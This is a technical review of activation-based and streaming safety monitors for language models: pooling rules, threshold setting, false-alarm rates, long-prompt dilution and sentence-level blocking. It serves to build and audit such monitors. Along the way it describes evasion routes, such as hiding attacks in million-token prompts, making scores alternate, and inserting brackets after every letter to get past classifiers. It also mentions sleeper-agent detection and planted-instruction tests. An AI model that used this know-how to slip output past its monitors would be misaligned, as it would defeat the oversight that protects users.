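Taking the maximum token score seems better suited to short spans than to whole exchanges. A name or a date has only a few tokens, whereas a long exchange has thousands, any of which could score high by accident. That may be why a gradual shift to the maximum worked well for Obeso and colleagues but did worse than the weighted loss in Anthropic's test.

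*PGuard* (2026) describes a simpler approach, used in a monitor from Alibaba that reads a model's activations. The training data marks segments of each response, but the loss counts only selected tokens near the end of a segment, after the monitor has processed the evidence. The opening tokens therefore need no label.

### Rules for combining the scores

Once the probe is trained, the operator needs a rule that turns its token scores into one number to compare with the threshold. Such a rule is called pooling. The common ones are short enough to write out, with *T* for the number of tokens:

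- mean: (1/*T*) Σ_t *z*_t
- maximum: max_t *z*_t
- softmax pooling: Σ_t *w*_t *z*_t, with weights *w*_t computed from the scores as in the loss above
- exponential moving average: *m*_t = α*z*_t + (1 − α)*m*_(t−1)
- sliding-window mean: *s*_t = (*z*_t + *z*_(t−1) + … + *z*_(t−M+1)) / *M*
- maximum of rolling means: max_t *s*_t
- *k* in a row: max_t min(*z*_t, *z*_(t−1), …, *z*_(t−k+1)).

The moving average and the sliding-window mean still give one number per token, so the operator takes the highest value to get a single verdict. The last rule raises an alarm only if *k* consecutive tokens pass the threshold. The streaming monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses this rule with *k* = 2 to prevent spurious flags, and gives the response the harm category of the second token. The rule of Li and colleagues instead counts harmful tokens anywhere in the response, so scattered errors in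 a long harmless response can add up to an alarm.

Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. Kramár and colleagues first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector **y**_t. One learned vector, **q**, determines how much weight the token gets, and another, **v**, determines its score:

Σ_t *a*_t (**v** · **y**_t), with *a*_t = exp(**q** · **y**_t) / Σ_s exp(**q** · **y**_s).

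A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. The weights need not rise with the scores, so a head can give a lot of weight to a token that strongly suggests the text is harmless.

MultiMax, a rule that Kramár and colleagues introduce, drops the weights and takes the highest score for each head *h*:

Σ_h max_t (**v**_h · **y**_t).

If one head responds to the name of a target and another to a request for working attack code, MultiMax can add their scores even when the name and the request are thousands of tokens apart.

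### Ten harmful tokens in a thousand

Take a response of 1,000 tokens in which ten consecutive tokens score +5 and the other 990 score −3. Its mean is

(10 × 5 − 990 × 3) / 1,000 = −2.92.

Compare it with a harmless response in which one stray token scores +5 and the other 999 score −3.

| Rule | Ten harmful tokens in a row | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.92 | −2.99 |
| Softmax pooling, τ = 5 | −2.62 | −2.96 |
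| Softmax pooling, τ = 1 | +4.74 | +2.99 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5, highest value | +4.99 | +1 |
| Best ten-token window | +5 | −2.2 |
| Two in a row | +5 | −3 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean misses the harmful passage, and the maximum raises a false alarm on the stray token. The moving average also raises a false alarm, since it rises from −3 to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = +1. The ten-token window and the two-in-a-row rule classify both responses correctly.

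The mean ranks the two responses correctly, but by a margin of only 0.07. Real responses differ in their background scores, for instance because one is about chemistry and another about gardening, and those differences would easily hide such a small margin.

The example suits the ten-token window because the harm is exactly ten tokens long. If only three tokens in a row score +5 and the other seven score −3, the best window averages (3 × 5 − 7 × 3) / 10 = −0.6 and raises no alarm, while the moving average reaches +4. An invented year may be a single token, in which case any rule that smooths out stray spikes will also remove the evidence of the error. Obeso and colleagues use the maximum score within each span and accept that stray spikes will count.

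Longer windows suppress spikes from stray tokens better, but they also dilute harmful passages more. With a 16-token window, the harmful passage scores +2 and the stray token −2.5. With a 100-token window, the harmful passage scores −2.2, no higher than a stray token in the ten-token window. Longer windows also react later. The score first passes 0 at the fourth harmful token with the ten-token window and at the seventh with the 16-token window.

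The two-in-a-row rule, which looks ideal here, fails if the scores alternate between +5 and −3, because no two neighbouring tokens both score high. The highest ten-token average would be +1, and the moving average would climb to about +2.3. Such alternation is plausible because attackers got past Anthropic's older classifiers by having the model put a pair of brackets after every letter, and a monitor might well score the letters high and the brackets low.

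A moving average can be smoother than the one in the table. With α = 0.5, the latest token counts for half of the total and the one before it for a quarter, so earlier tokens have little weight. Setting α = 0.12 roughly matches a 16-token window. The stray token then raises the average only to about −2.1, while the harmful passage raises it to about +2.7. Cunningham and colleagues trained with the window but use a moving average in deployment, because it requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

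### Evidence in one word or in the whole text

Tests on different behaviours show that the best rule depends on where in the text the evidence lies. For high-stakes prompts, McKenzie and colleagues got the best results from attention, softmax pooling and the mean, all of which use every token. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the entire situation. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close only on one set of medical dialogues, where a few words may have been enough to tell whether the stakes were high. A probe that read only the last token did poorly throughout.

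The number of labels also mattered. The mean did best with small training sets, while attention and softmax pooling needed more examples to match it. The gap between the three was small, so a builder with few labels loses little performance by starting with the mean.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B. On high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, a mean-pooled probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.77, while attention pooling reached 0.76 and the last-token probes 0.69. For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, a last-token probe was best at 0.88 and the two mean-pooled probes came last.

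This happened because the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" followed by a country, and differed mainly in the final word. Averaging over the shared words diluted the signal from that word. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could learn which words to weight most, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the country. Few real replies follow a template this closely, so the result is better evidence of how averaging dilutes a signal than of how to detect sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio also didn't check how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, so some of the score may reflect mere echoing.

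Bajwa and Poesio found another source of dilution that is easy to remove. The marker tokens around each message made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples. Because these markers are the same in every example, the researchers left them out before pooling.

### Anthropic's tests of smoothing and loss

Cunningham and colleagues changed one part of their probe at a time and tested each version on their recorded attacks. They reset the threshold each time to keep the refusal rate the same, so that no version could look better just by raising more alarms.

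Smoothing and the weighted loss performed best together, which is consistent with how they work. Under the weighted loss, a probe can match a harmful label by giving a high score anywhere in the exchange, so without smoothing a single odd token would be enough. Smoothing averages the scores over 16 tokens, so the high score has to come from a passage that looks harmful throughout.

Results improved as the window grew from one token to about 16 and got worse beyond that, perhaps because short windows let spikes through and long ones dilute the harm. Using fewer layers also weakened the probe.

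The attacks in these tests all sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where a useful answer runs to many sentences, so the 16-token setting may be too long for catching a leaked phone number. An attack counted as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this may make the attacks' success rates look too low. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the probe on much longer ones.

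### Learned memory

Moving averages and windows treat every response alike. The monitor in *PGuard* can learn what to remember. One version keeps several moving averages of the activations, some with a short memory and some with a long one, and uses attention to combine them with the current token. Another uses a gated recurrent unit, a small network with a state **c**_t that it updates at each token:

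**c**_t = (1 − **u**_t) ⊙ **c**_(t−1) + **u**_t ⊙ **ĉ**_t,

where **ĉ**_t is a proposed new state and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. This has the form of a moving average, except that the network computes the weight **u**_t afresh from the current token and the previous state. It can keep the memory of a suspicious passage through a stretch of filler and update quickly when something new appears.

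On eight sets of responses, memory raised the average F1 from 0.815 to between 0.845 and 0.858 with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.795 to between 0.833 and 0.860 with Qwen3.5-9B. On prompts, the gain was at most 0.014. Neither kind of memory was consistently better than the other. On prompts about cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, Qwen3.5-9B did best without memory, scoring 0.833 against 0.789 and 0.773 with the two kinds of memory.

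These comparisons are with a monitor that judges each token separately, so they don't show that learned memory beats a plain 16-token average of the scores, which is much easier to build. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the versions with memory slowed the whole system by less than 2.4%, and the one without by less than 1.3%. The slowdown is small partly because the monitor calculates a risk score only every few tokens, while updating its memory at every token.

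### Very long prompts

Dilution gets far worse when a prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on prompts filled with code, close to Gemini's million-token limit. The harmful prompts included a request for help with a cyberattack, placed before the code, after it or just before its last part. The table also gives the results for short attacks. The last column is the paper's weighted error over all nine test sets.

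| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Moving average, highest value | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
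| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Mean and attention pooling worked tolerably on short attacks but missed nearly all of those in the long prompts. The mean fails there because the attack makes up so few of the tokens. For example, ten tokens at +5 among 900,000 at −3 raise the mean by less than 0.0001.

Attention pooling can give the telling tokens more weight, but a long prompt still dilutes them because the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If each of the ten harmful tokens gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they get 86% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, and the pooled score is +3.9. In a 1,000-token prompt, their share falls to 36% and the score to −0.1. In a 100,000-token prompt, their share is 0.5% and the score is −2.96. Training on short prompts doesn't push a probe to learn a larger ratio, because 55 is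 already large enough for those prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, attention pooling raised no false alarms on very long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. This contradicts their written claim that it raises too many alarms on long inputs.

Rules based on a maximum have the opposite weakness. They caught almost every long attack, but every token in a million-token prompt is another chance for a stray high score. The moving average used α = 0.5, so a single high score could raise it sharply. It flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. MultiMax with 20 heads adds up 20 separate maxima, each of which tends to grow with the length of the prompt. Because Kramár and colleagues had set the threshold on short prompts, this growth probably explains much of MultiMax's 82% false positive rate.

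The probe chosen for further work applies attention inside a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result from any window. The weights add up to 1 within each window, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute them, and a single stray token must outweigh its nine neighbours to produce a high result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and independently found rules much like MultiMax. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, too close to the windowed probe's error to tell the two apart.

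Training on long prompts with ordinary attention pooling also solved the problem. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. A better pooling rule achieved about the same accuracy using only short training prompts.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Performance varied especially widely for the MultiMax rules, so training a MultiMax probe only once could produce a much worse probe than the one in the table.

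Windows and maxima have no such advantage when the texts in use resemble those in training. On public datasets of this kind, covering subjects such as ethics and news, plain attention pooling was among the best rules. Its median AUROC was about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's and slightly higher than MultiMax's. Operators that limit prompts to a few thousand tokens can reasonably keep attention pooling. If a service accepts whole code repositories, its operator should test the monitor on inputs of that length with known attacks hidden in them before trusting any score from a short benchmark.

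## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

An operator usually sets a threshold by choosing a maximum false alarm rate, such as 5%, and looking for the most sensitive threshold that stays within it. The operator also needs to specify whether that rate is a percentage of tokens, responses or conversations, because a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens could raise a false alarm on 39% of harmless responses and 99% of harmless conversations.

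### From one check to a whole unit

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags harmless text with probability *p* at each check, and makes *n* checks within one alarm unit. The unit passes without an alarm only if all *n* checks do. If the checks are independent, this has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If false positives are independent, an agent that takes ten steps, with a 5% false-positive rate at each, has a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With 20 steps, the chance is 64%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token, the chance is 1 − 0.999^500 = 39% for a 500-token response and 99% for a conversation with ten such responses. Keeping the rate per response at 5% would require a rate per token of about 0.01%.

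Without independence, the rate per check determines the rate per unit only within wide limits, for which Gao gives a short proof:

*p* ≤ rate per unit ≤ min(1, *np*).

The lower limit holds because a unit raises an alarm at least as often as its first check does. The upper limit holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The agent's rate per task is at the lower limit, 5%, if its ten checks always fire together, and at the upper limit, 50%, if no two ever fire in the same task. For the 500-token response, the rate could be anything from 0.1% to 50%.

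The scores of neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Their activations are computed from almost the same text, so anything that makes a harmless passage look dangerous, such as a list of chemicals in a gardening answer, tends to raise the scores of all the tokens around it. Smoothing increases this dependence, because two neighbouring 16-token averages share 15 scores. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026), which studies a different kind of token score, derives a limit on how far neighbouring scores can differ. It also finds that scores are less steady at the start of a text.

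Suppose a builder runs a monitor on 1,000 harmless responses of 500 tokens each, and it flags 500 of the 500,000 tokens, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token. If the flags come in runs of 25, at most 20 responses raise an alarm, or 2%. If each flag falls in a different response, 500 responses do, or 50%. The builder therefore has to measure the rate per response directly.

### Setting the threshold on the highest score

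A response raises an alarm if and only if its highest token score passes the threshold. The builder can therefore run the monitor on harmless responses, record each response's highest score (after any smoothing), and set the threshold from these maxima. With 1,000 harmless responses and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 51st-highest maximum, and the 50 responses above it raise an alarm. This method needs no assumption about how tokens depend on each other, because the maxima already reflect that dependence. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using the share of healthy responses that raise any alarm.

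The same rule applies to larger checks. Yu and colleagues count a harmless response as a false alarm if their monitor flags it at the end of any sentence, which is stricter than judging only the finished response. A conversation's score is the highest score of any of its turns.

A threshold that works on single messages can fail on conversations. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), one classifier kept its fixed threshold while monitoring every user message, and flagged all of the harmless conversations. It also flagged every attack, so its 63% accuracy was the share of conversations that were attacks. The paper's own method, which reads all the user's messages so far, flagged 22% of the harmless conversations and missed 4% of the attacks. Those percentages fit a test with only 41 harmless conversations, so the 22% is probably nine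 conversations.

The harmless units used to set a threshold should be as long as those in live use, because a monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer unit.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%.

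In general, if π is the share of units that are harmful (the base rate),

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to work out precision at a realistic base rate instead of at the share of harmful examples in the test set.

When harm is this rare, detecting more of it hardly changes precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of 9%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate.

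The assumed 90% detection rate is also optimistic at such a low false-positive rate. *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies* reports that a detector of sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, caught 97% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%. On the million exchanges, the 0.1% setting would give 26 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, while the 1% setting would give 89 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

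*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures one detector's precision on three datasets with different base rates. Precision was 100% where every example was positive, as it would be for any detector, 91% where 82% were positive, and 18% where 10.5% were positive. For the third dataset, the formula for precision predicts 17.7% from the detector's error rates and the base rate, while averaging the first two precisions would predict 95%.

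*HALLMARK* (2026) shows the same problem in reference checking. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are real, a precision of about 4%. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the invented references, but their precision was under 3% because they flagged more of the real ones. At any given base rate, the checker with the higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate has the higher precision.

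Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. In the example, one flagged exchange in 12 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so the monitor is a useful filter for a second check. An alarm would be a poor reason to end a conversation or take up a reviewer's time.

### How many harmless units a threshold needs

A threshold that stays within the false-positive budget on a sample may exceed it in use, because the sample may by chance contain unusually few high-scoring harmless units. Gao therefore requires 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is within the budget.

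The strictest threshold a sample can support is the highest score among its *m* harmless units, with an alarm only for anything higher. Suppose a threshold has a true false-positive rate of α, exactly at the budget. The probability that *m* independent harmless units all stay at or below it is (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, which gives

*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed |
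|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small budgets, the number is close to 3 divided by the budget. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the threshold catches anything.

More units allow a lower threshold. With 100 harmless units and a 5% budget, the builder can use the second-highest score. If the true rate at a threshold were 5%, the probability of at most one alarm among the 100 would be

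0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 3.7%,

which is below the 5% limit. The third-highest score would allow two alarms, and the corresponding probability is 11.8%, so it doesn't qualify.

The units must be independent. The 500 tokens of one response count as one unit. Ten attempts at the same task also count as one unit if the operator counts alarms by task. A builder with thousands of rows of data may therefore have far too few independent units. If no score qualifies, Gao's rule sets no threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

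### Controlling the risk over a sequence

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same idea to a monitor that checks a sequence step by step. The steps can be tokens, stages of a solution or turns in a conversation. Their score *s*_t measures safety, so the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold λ. They define the false-alarm risk as

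*R*(λ) = Pr(*s*_t < λ for at least one step *t* | the sequence is safe).

Each safe sequence counts once, whether one step or fifty would have raised the alarm. Steps within a sequence can depend on each other in any way, but the sequences must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition.

Schirmer and colleagues offer two ways to set λ. The first, conformal risk control, keeps the risk within the budget ε on average over all the samples the builder might have drawn. If *k* of *n* safe sequences raise an alarm, it chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

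(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 counts the next sequence as if it were a false alarm. This rule can set a threshold for a 5% budget with only 19 safe sequences. The second method, like Gao, requires the risk to stay within the budget with high probability, so it needs more data or a stricter threshold.

The difference is large with 100 harmless units and a 5% false-alarm budget. The table assumes that no two scores are equal. Its first row shows the result when a builder simply lets five of the 100 units raise an alarm.

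| Rule | Alarms allowed in the sample | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the sample | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

A bound on the average false-alarm rate may be enough for a builder who sets many thresholds, but an operator with a single monitor sets only one, and a 44% chance of exceeding the budget is hard to call a guarantee. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a conformal threshold to warn of agent failures, with a 10% false-alarm budget per successful run, and note that it bounds the rate only in expectation. Their monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

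Schirmer and colleagues tested their two methods for setting thresholds on maths solutions and on conversations with people trying to elicit harmful output. Each method kept false alarms within its guarantee. Both performed about as well as a more complex method that learns how scores are distributed at every step. One version of that more complex method exceeded its false-alarm limit on solutions by Mistral-7B at the 5% and 10% levels.

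How much a threshold caught depended on the score it was applied to. A model trained to detect harmful tokens caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset, while Llama Guard caught under 80% of the harmful conversations in another. For maths, a model that scores each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions at a budget near 30%, and the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions caught about half. A single threshold doesn't account for any tendency of scores to rise or fall with the step number, and Schirmer and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for each step might improve results.

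The method can bound missed harm instead. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) collects malicious conversations, labels the turn at which each one succeeds, and chooses the threshold so that a set share, such as 95%, end before that turn. The guarantee requires the conversations to be exchangeable but not the turns, so it allows an attacker to change tactics within a conversation. It holds only on average over samples, and it doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that ended every conversation at the start would satisfy it.

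Bounds on missed attacks are harder to trust than bounds on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly selected teams of attackers to produce the sample of attacks, but the people who later attack the service aren't a random draw from those teams. Harmless traffic is easier to sample, and harmless users have no reason to look for the monitor's weak spots.

### High AUROC, few detections

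AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, most of them far higher than any operator would accept. Suppose every attack of one kind scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate catches none of these attacks, while one set for 7% catches them all.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found nearly this pattern in practice. They tested four monitors that read a model's internals, on four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. One monitor, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, some harmless and some malicious. On Llama-2, its AUROC was 0.94 for attacks that append an optimised string to a request, yet it caught only 11% of them when the target false-positive rate was 5% and the actual rate was 5.4%. At an actual rate of 7.6%,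 it caught all of them. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.92 and MTK caught one attack in 500.

At a 1% budget, none of the four monitors caught more than 42% of attacks on any model, averaged over the 12 kinds of attack, although average AUROCs reached 0.96. A simple text monitor that looks for improbable strings did much worse on average, but it caught every appended-string attack on three of the four models, which the average doesn't show.

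Improving a detector's performance on one kind of attack can sometimes make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the appended-string attacks. On Llama-3, detection of these attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target attacks from 44% to 32%, and of the others from 47% to 10%. The team reset the threshold each time, so a looser false-alarm budget doesn't explain the changes.

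### Harmless test prompts and live traffic

A threshold stays within its false-positive budget only on traffic like the sample used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Chance could explain a rate of up to about 9% with a sample this small. Thresholds set on equally large samples of real users' prompts gave lower false-positive rates, so the main cause was the kind of prompt.

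Resetting the threshold on real prompts cut MTK's false-positive rate to 3–5%, but it also cut the average detection rate on Llama-2 from 97% to 57%. Much of the apparent detection had come from a threshold that was too low.

Most false alarms can also fall on one group of users without this being visible in the overall false-positive rate. Anthropic's tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* found a false-positive rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set, so a chemistry teaching service would need to measure its own rate.

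### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested the 95% confidence rule on the four tasks from the comparison of probes with text monitors. No monitor met the audit's requirement of catching at least 80% of positive cases at both a 5% and a 10% budget. In the table, "combined" monitors use both text and activations.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms at the two budgets |
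|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, combined | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 0.7%, 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 2.4%, 9.1% |
| Planted instructions, activations | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 0%, 18.7% |
| Planted instructions, combined | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 0%, 20.0% |
| Browser failures, activations | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

For high-stakes prompts, part of the shortfall comes from the confidence requirement. Gao had only 69 harmless prompts for setting the threshold, so at the 5% budget only the highest score qualified, and the actual false-positive rate was far below the budget. A larger sample might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more. For refusals, the sample was large enough, but even without the confidence requirement the activation monitor caught only 75% at the 5% budget, because too many harmless requests scored as high as the ones the model refused.

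For planted instructions, alarms were counted per case, and an agent attempted each case ten times. Attempts in which the agent behaved safely counted towards the false alarm rate, and attempts in which it obeyed the attacker counted towards the detection rate, so a case with both kinds counted in both rates. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. But of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% limit on false alarms and four at the 10% limit.

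The other two monitors in the table exceeded the 10% budget. The activation monitor's threshold was set using 100 harmless cases, which gave 95% confidence that its false alarm rate was below 8.9%, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks must therefore have differed from the earlier ones in a way that affected the scores, and no calculation on the earlier cases could have revealed this.

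Changing the alarm unit also changed the results. At the 5% budget, a text monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, but two of 38 with ten attempts. Gao made this comparison after the main test, and both counts are small. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at this budget came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where the false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 3% overall.

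The browser test had only 23 independent harmless units for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-alarm budget. Its monitors therefore never raised an alarm, so their 0% false-positive rate is accurate but uninformative.

Retraining can improve an alarm even when it lowers the AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget did worse, catching 57% instead of 72%.

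The audit can't show how often activation monitors fail, because Gao didn't choose the four tasks at random and both agent tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model. The planted-instruction test also had only 38 of the 40 unsafe cases its plan required. Still, the audit shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can fail in several ways, each with a different remedy: more harmless units, a better score, or a sample closer to live traffic.

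### Choosing and reporting a threshold

1. Name the alarm unit and what an alarm triggers. Then work out the budget from the number of false alarms the operator can handle. A service with a million exchanges a day and room for 200 false alarms needs a rate of 0.02% per exchange.
2. Collect independent harmless units from traffic like that in live use, including long ones and requests close to the dangerous topic. For 95% confidence, collect at least three divided by the budget, which is about 15,000 exchanges in this example. Keep all attempts at the same task together, and use none of these units for training.
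3. Finish the monitor, including its pooling rule, before setting the threshold. Take the highest score in each unit and choose the lowest threshold that meets the confidence rule. If none qualifies, collect more units or accept a larger budget.
4. Test the fixed threshold once on new harmless and harmful units. If the false-positive rate is far over budget, look for a difference in traffic before choosing a new threshold, and test that one on units the monitor hasn't met.
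5. Report the alarm unit, the budget, the source and number of harmless units, and the actual false-positive rate for each kind of traffic. Give the detection rate for each kind of harm, with counts, and the expected precision at a stated base rate. AUROC can go beside these figures for comparing scores.

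## Stopping a response while it is being written

A monitor that flags a response before it is complete can keep the reader from seeing the rest. How much text it blocks depends on when the monitor runs and whether the reader can see text that it hasn't checked yet.

An operator that checks a response only once, after the last token, can hide the text until the check finishes, which makes the reader wait for the whole response. It can instead show the text as the model writes it and withdraw it after an alarm, but the reader may have copied it by then. A monitor that checks every token can stop the model mid-sentence, though the reader will already have seen the words that set off the alarm unless the operator holds tokens back.

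Yu and colleagues' monitor, SentGuard, checks the response at the end of each sentence. A buffer hides each sentence until it passes, while the model keeps writing. While the model writes sentence 6, SentGuard checks everything up to the end of sentence 5, and the reader sees sentence 4. If that check raises an alarm, the reader sees neither sentence 5 nor sentence 6.

### Measuring how early a monitor fires

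F1 gives no credit for an early alarm, so Yu and colleagues use three other measures:

- Detection@*k* is the share of unsafe responses that the monitor flags within the first *k* sentences.
- The mean first detection sentence is the average position of the first flagged sentence in unsafe responses.
- The streaming false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that the monitor flags at any check.

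Suppose a monitor raises its first flag on four unsafe responses at sentences 1, 2, 2 and 7, respectively. It flags three of the four by sentence 2, so its Detection@2 is 75%. Its mean first detection sentence is 3. If it also flags three of 50 safe responses at any point while they are being written, its streaming false-positive rate is 6%, even if it would have passed all three once they were complete.

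Detection@*k* counts sentences from the start of the response, wherever the harm begins. If the first harmful words come in sentence 5, an alarm at sentence 2 counts as a success, and a monitor that correctly raises no alarm until sentence 5 counts as a failure at *k* = 2. The measure therefore favours monitors that predict harm before it appears. Kavumba and colleagues instead count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence and late if it comes afterwards, so they also count premature alarms as on time.

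### SentGuard's results

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with seven other models on five datasets. They created one of the datasets, StreamSafe, and SentGuard's training data came from the same collection. The table therefore shows false positives on StreamSafe separately from the average on the other four datasets. SentGuard's figure for StreamSafe is derived from its reported averages.

| Monitor | Caught within two sentences, all five datasets | False positives, four outside datasets | False positives, StreamSafe |
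|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 69.6% | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, generative | 77.9% | 11.8% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 16.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 13.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 7.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 66.3% | 20.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 53.6% | 8.8% | 9.8% |

SentGuard caught 90.5% of the unsafe responses within two sentences, with an average streaming false-positive rate of 7.41% over all five datasets. Its first detection came at sentence 1.72 on average. It also caught about 91% within two sentences on average across the four outside datasets, so its early detection doesn't depend on the home dataset. Among those four, its lead over other monitors was largest on WildGuardTest, where it caught 89% within two sentences and the next best monitors caught 71%.

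Much of this seems to come from training on partial responses. Yu and colleagues trained one version on complete responses only and another on both complete and partial ones. On WildGuardTest, adding partial responses raised detection within two sentences from 61% to 89% and moved the mean first detection from sentence 8.9 to 2.6. On StreamSafe, it raised detection within two sentences from 67% to 90%, but detection within one sentence only from 50% to 55%.

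The paper argues that the improvement is more than a shift in the threshold, since detection also improved at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence. The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates for either version, which would settle the question.

### Whether checking every token causes false alarms

Yu and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that token-level monitors raise frequent false alarms because they judge fragments of meaning. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which gives a verdict at every token, had an average false-positive rate of 9.3%, compared with SentGuard's 7.4%. Nearly all of that gap comes from StreamSafe. On the four outside datasets, Qwen3Guard averaged 8.5% and SentGuard 8.1%, and Qwen3Guard had the lower rate on two of them.

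The guard models trained on whole responses did far worse on StreamSafe, flagging between 27% and 59% of its safe responses when judging them before they were complete. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and reasoning that restates a dangerous request before refusing it may look harmful if it is cut off before the refusal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with instructions alone, flagged 7% and 10%, so training on partial text isn't the only way to reduce these false alarms.

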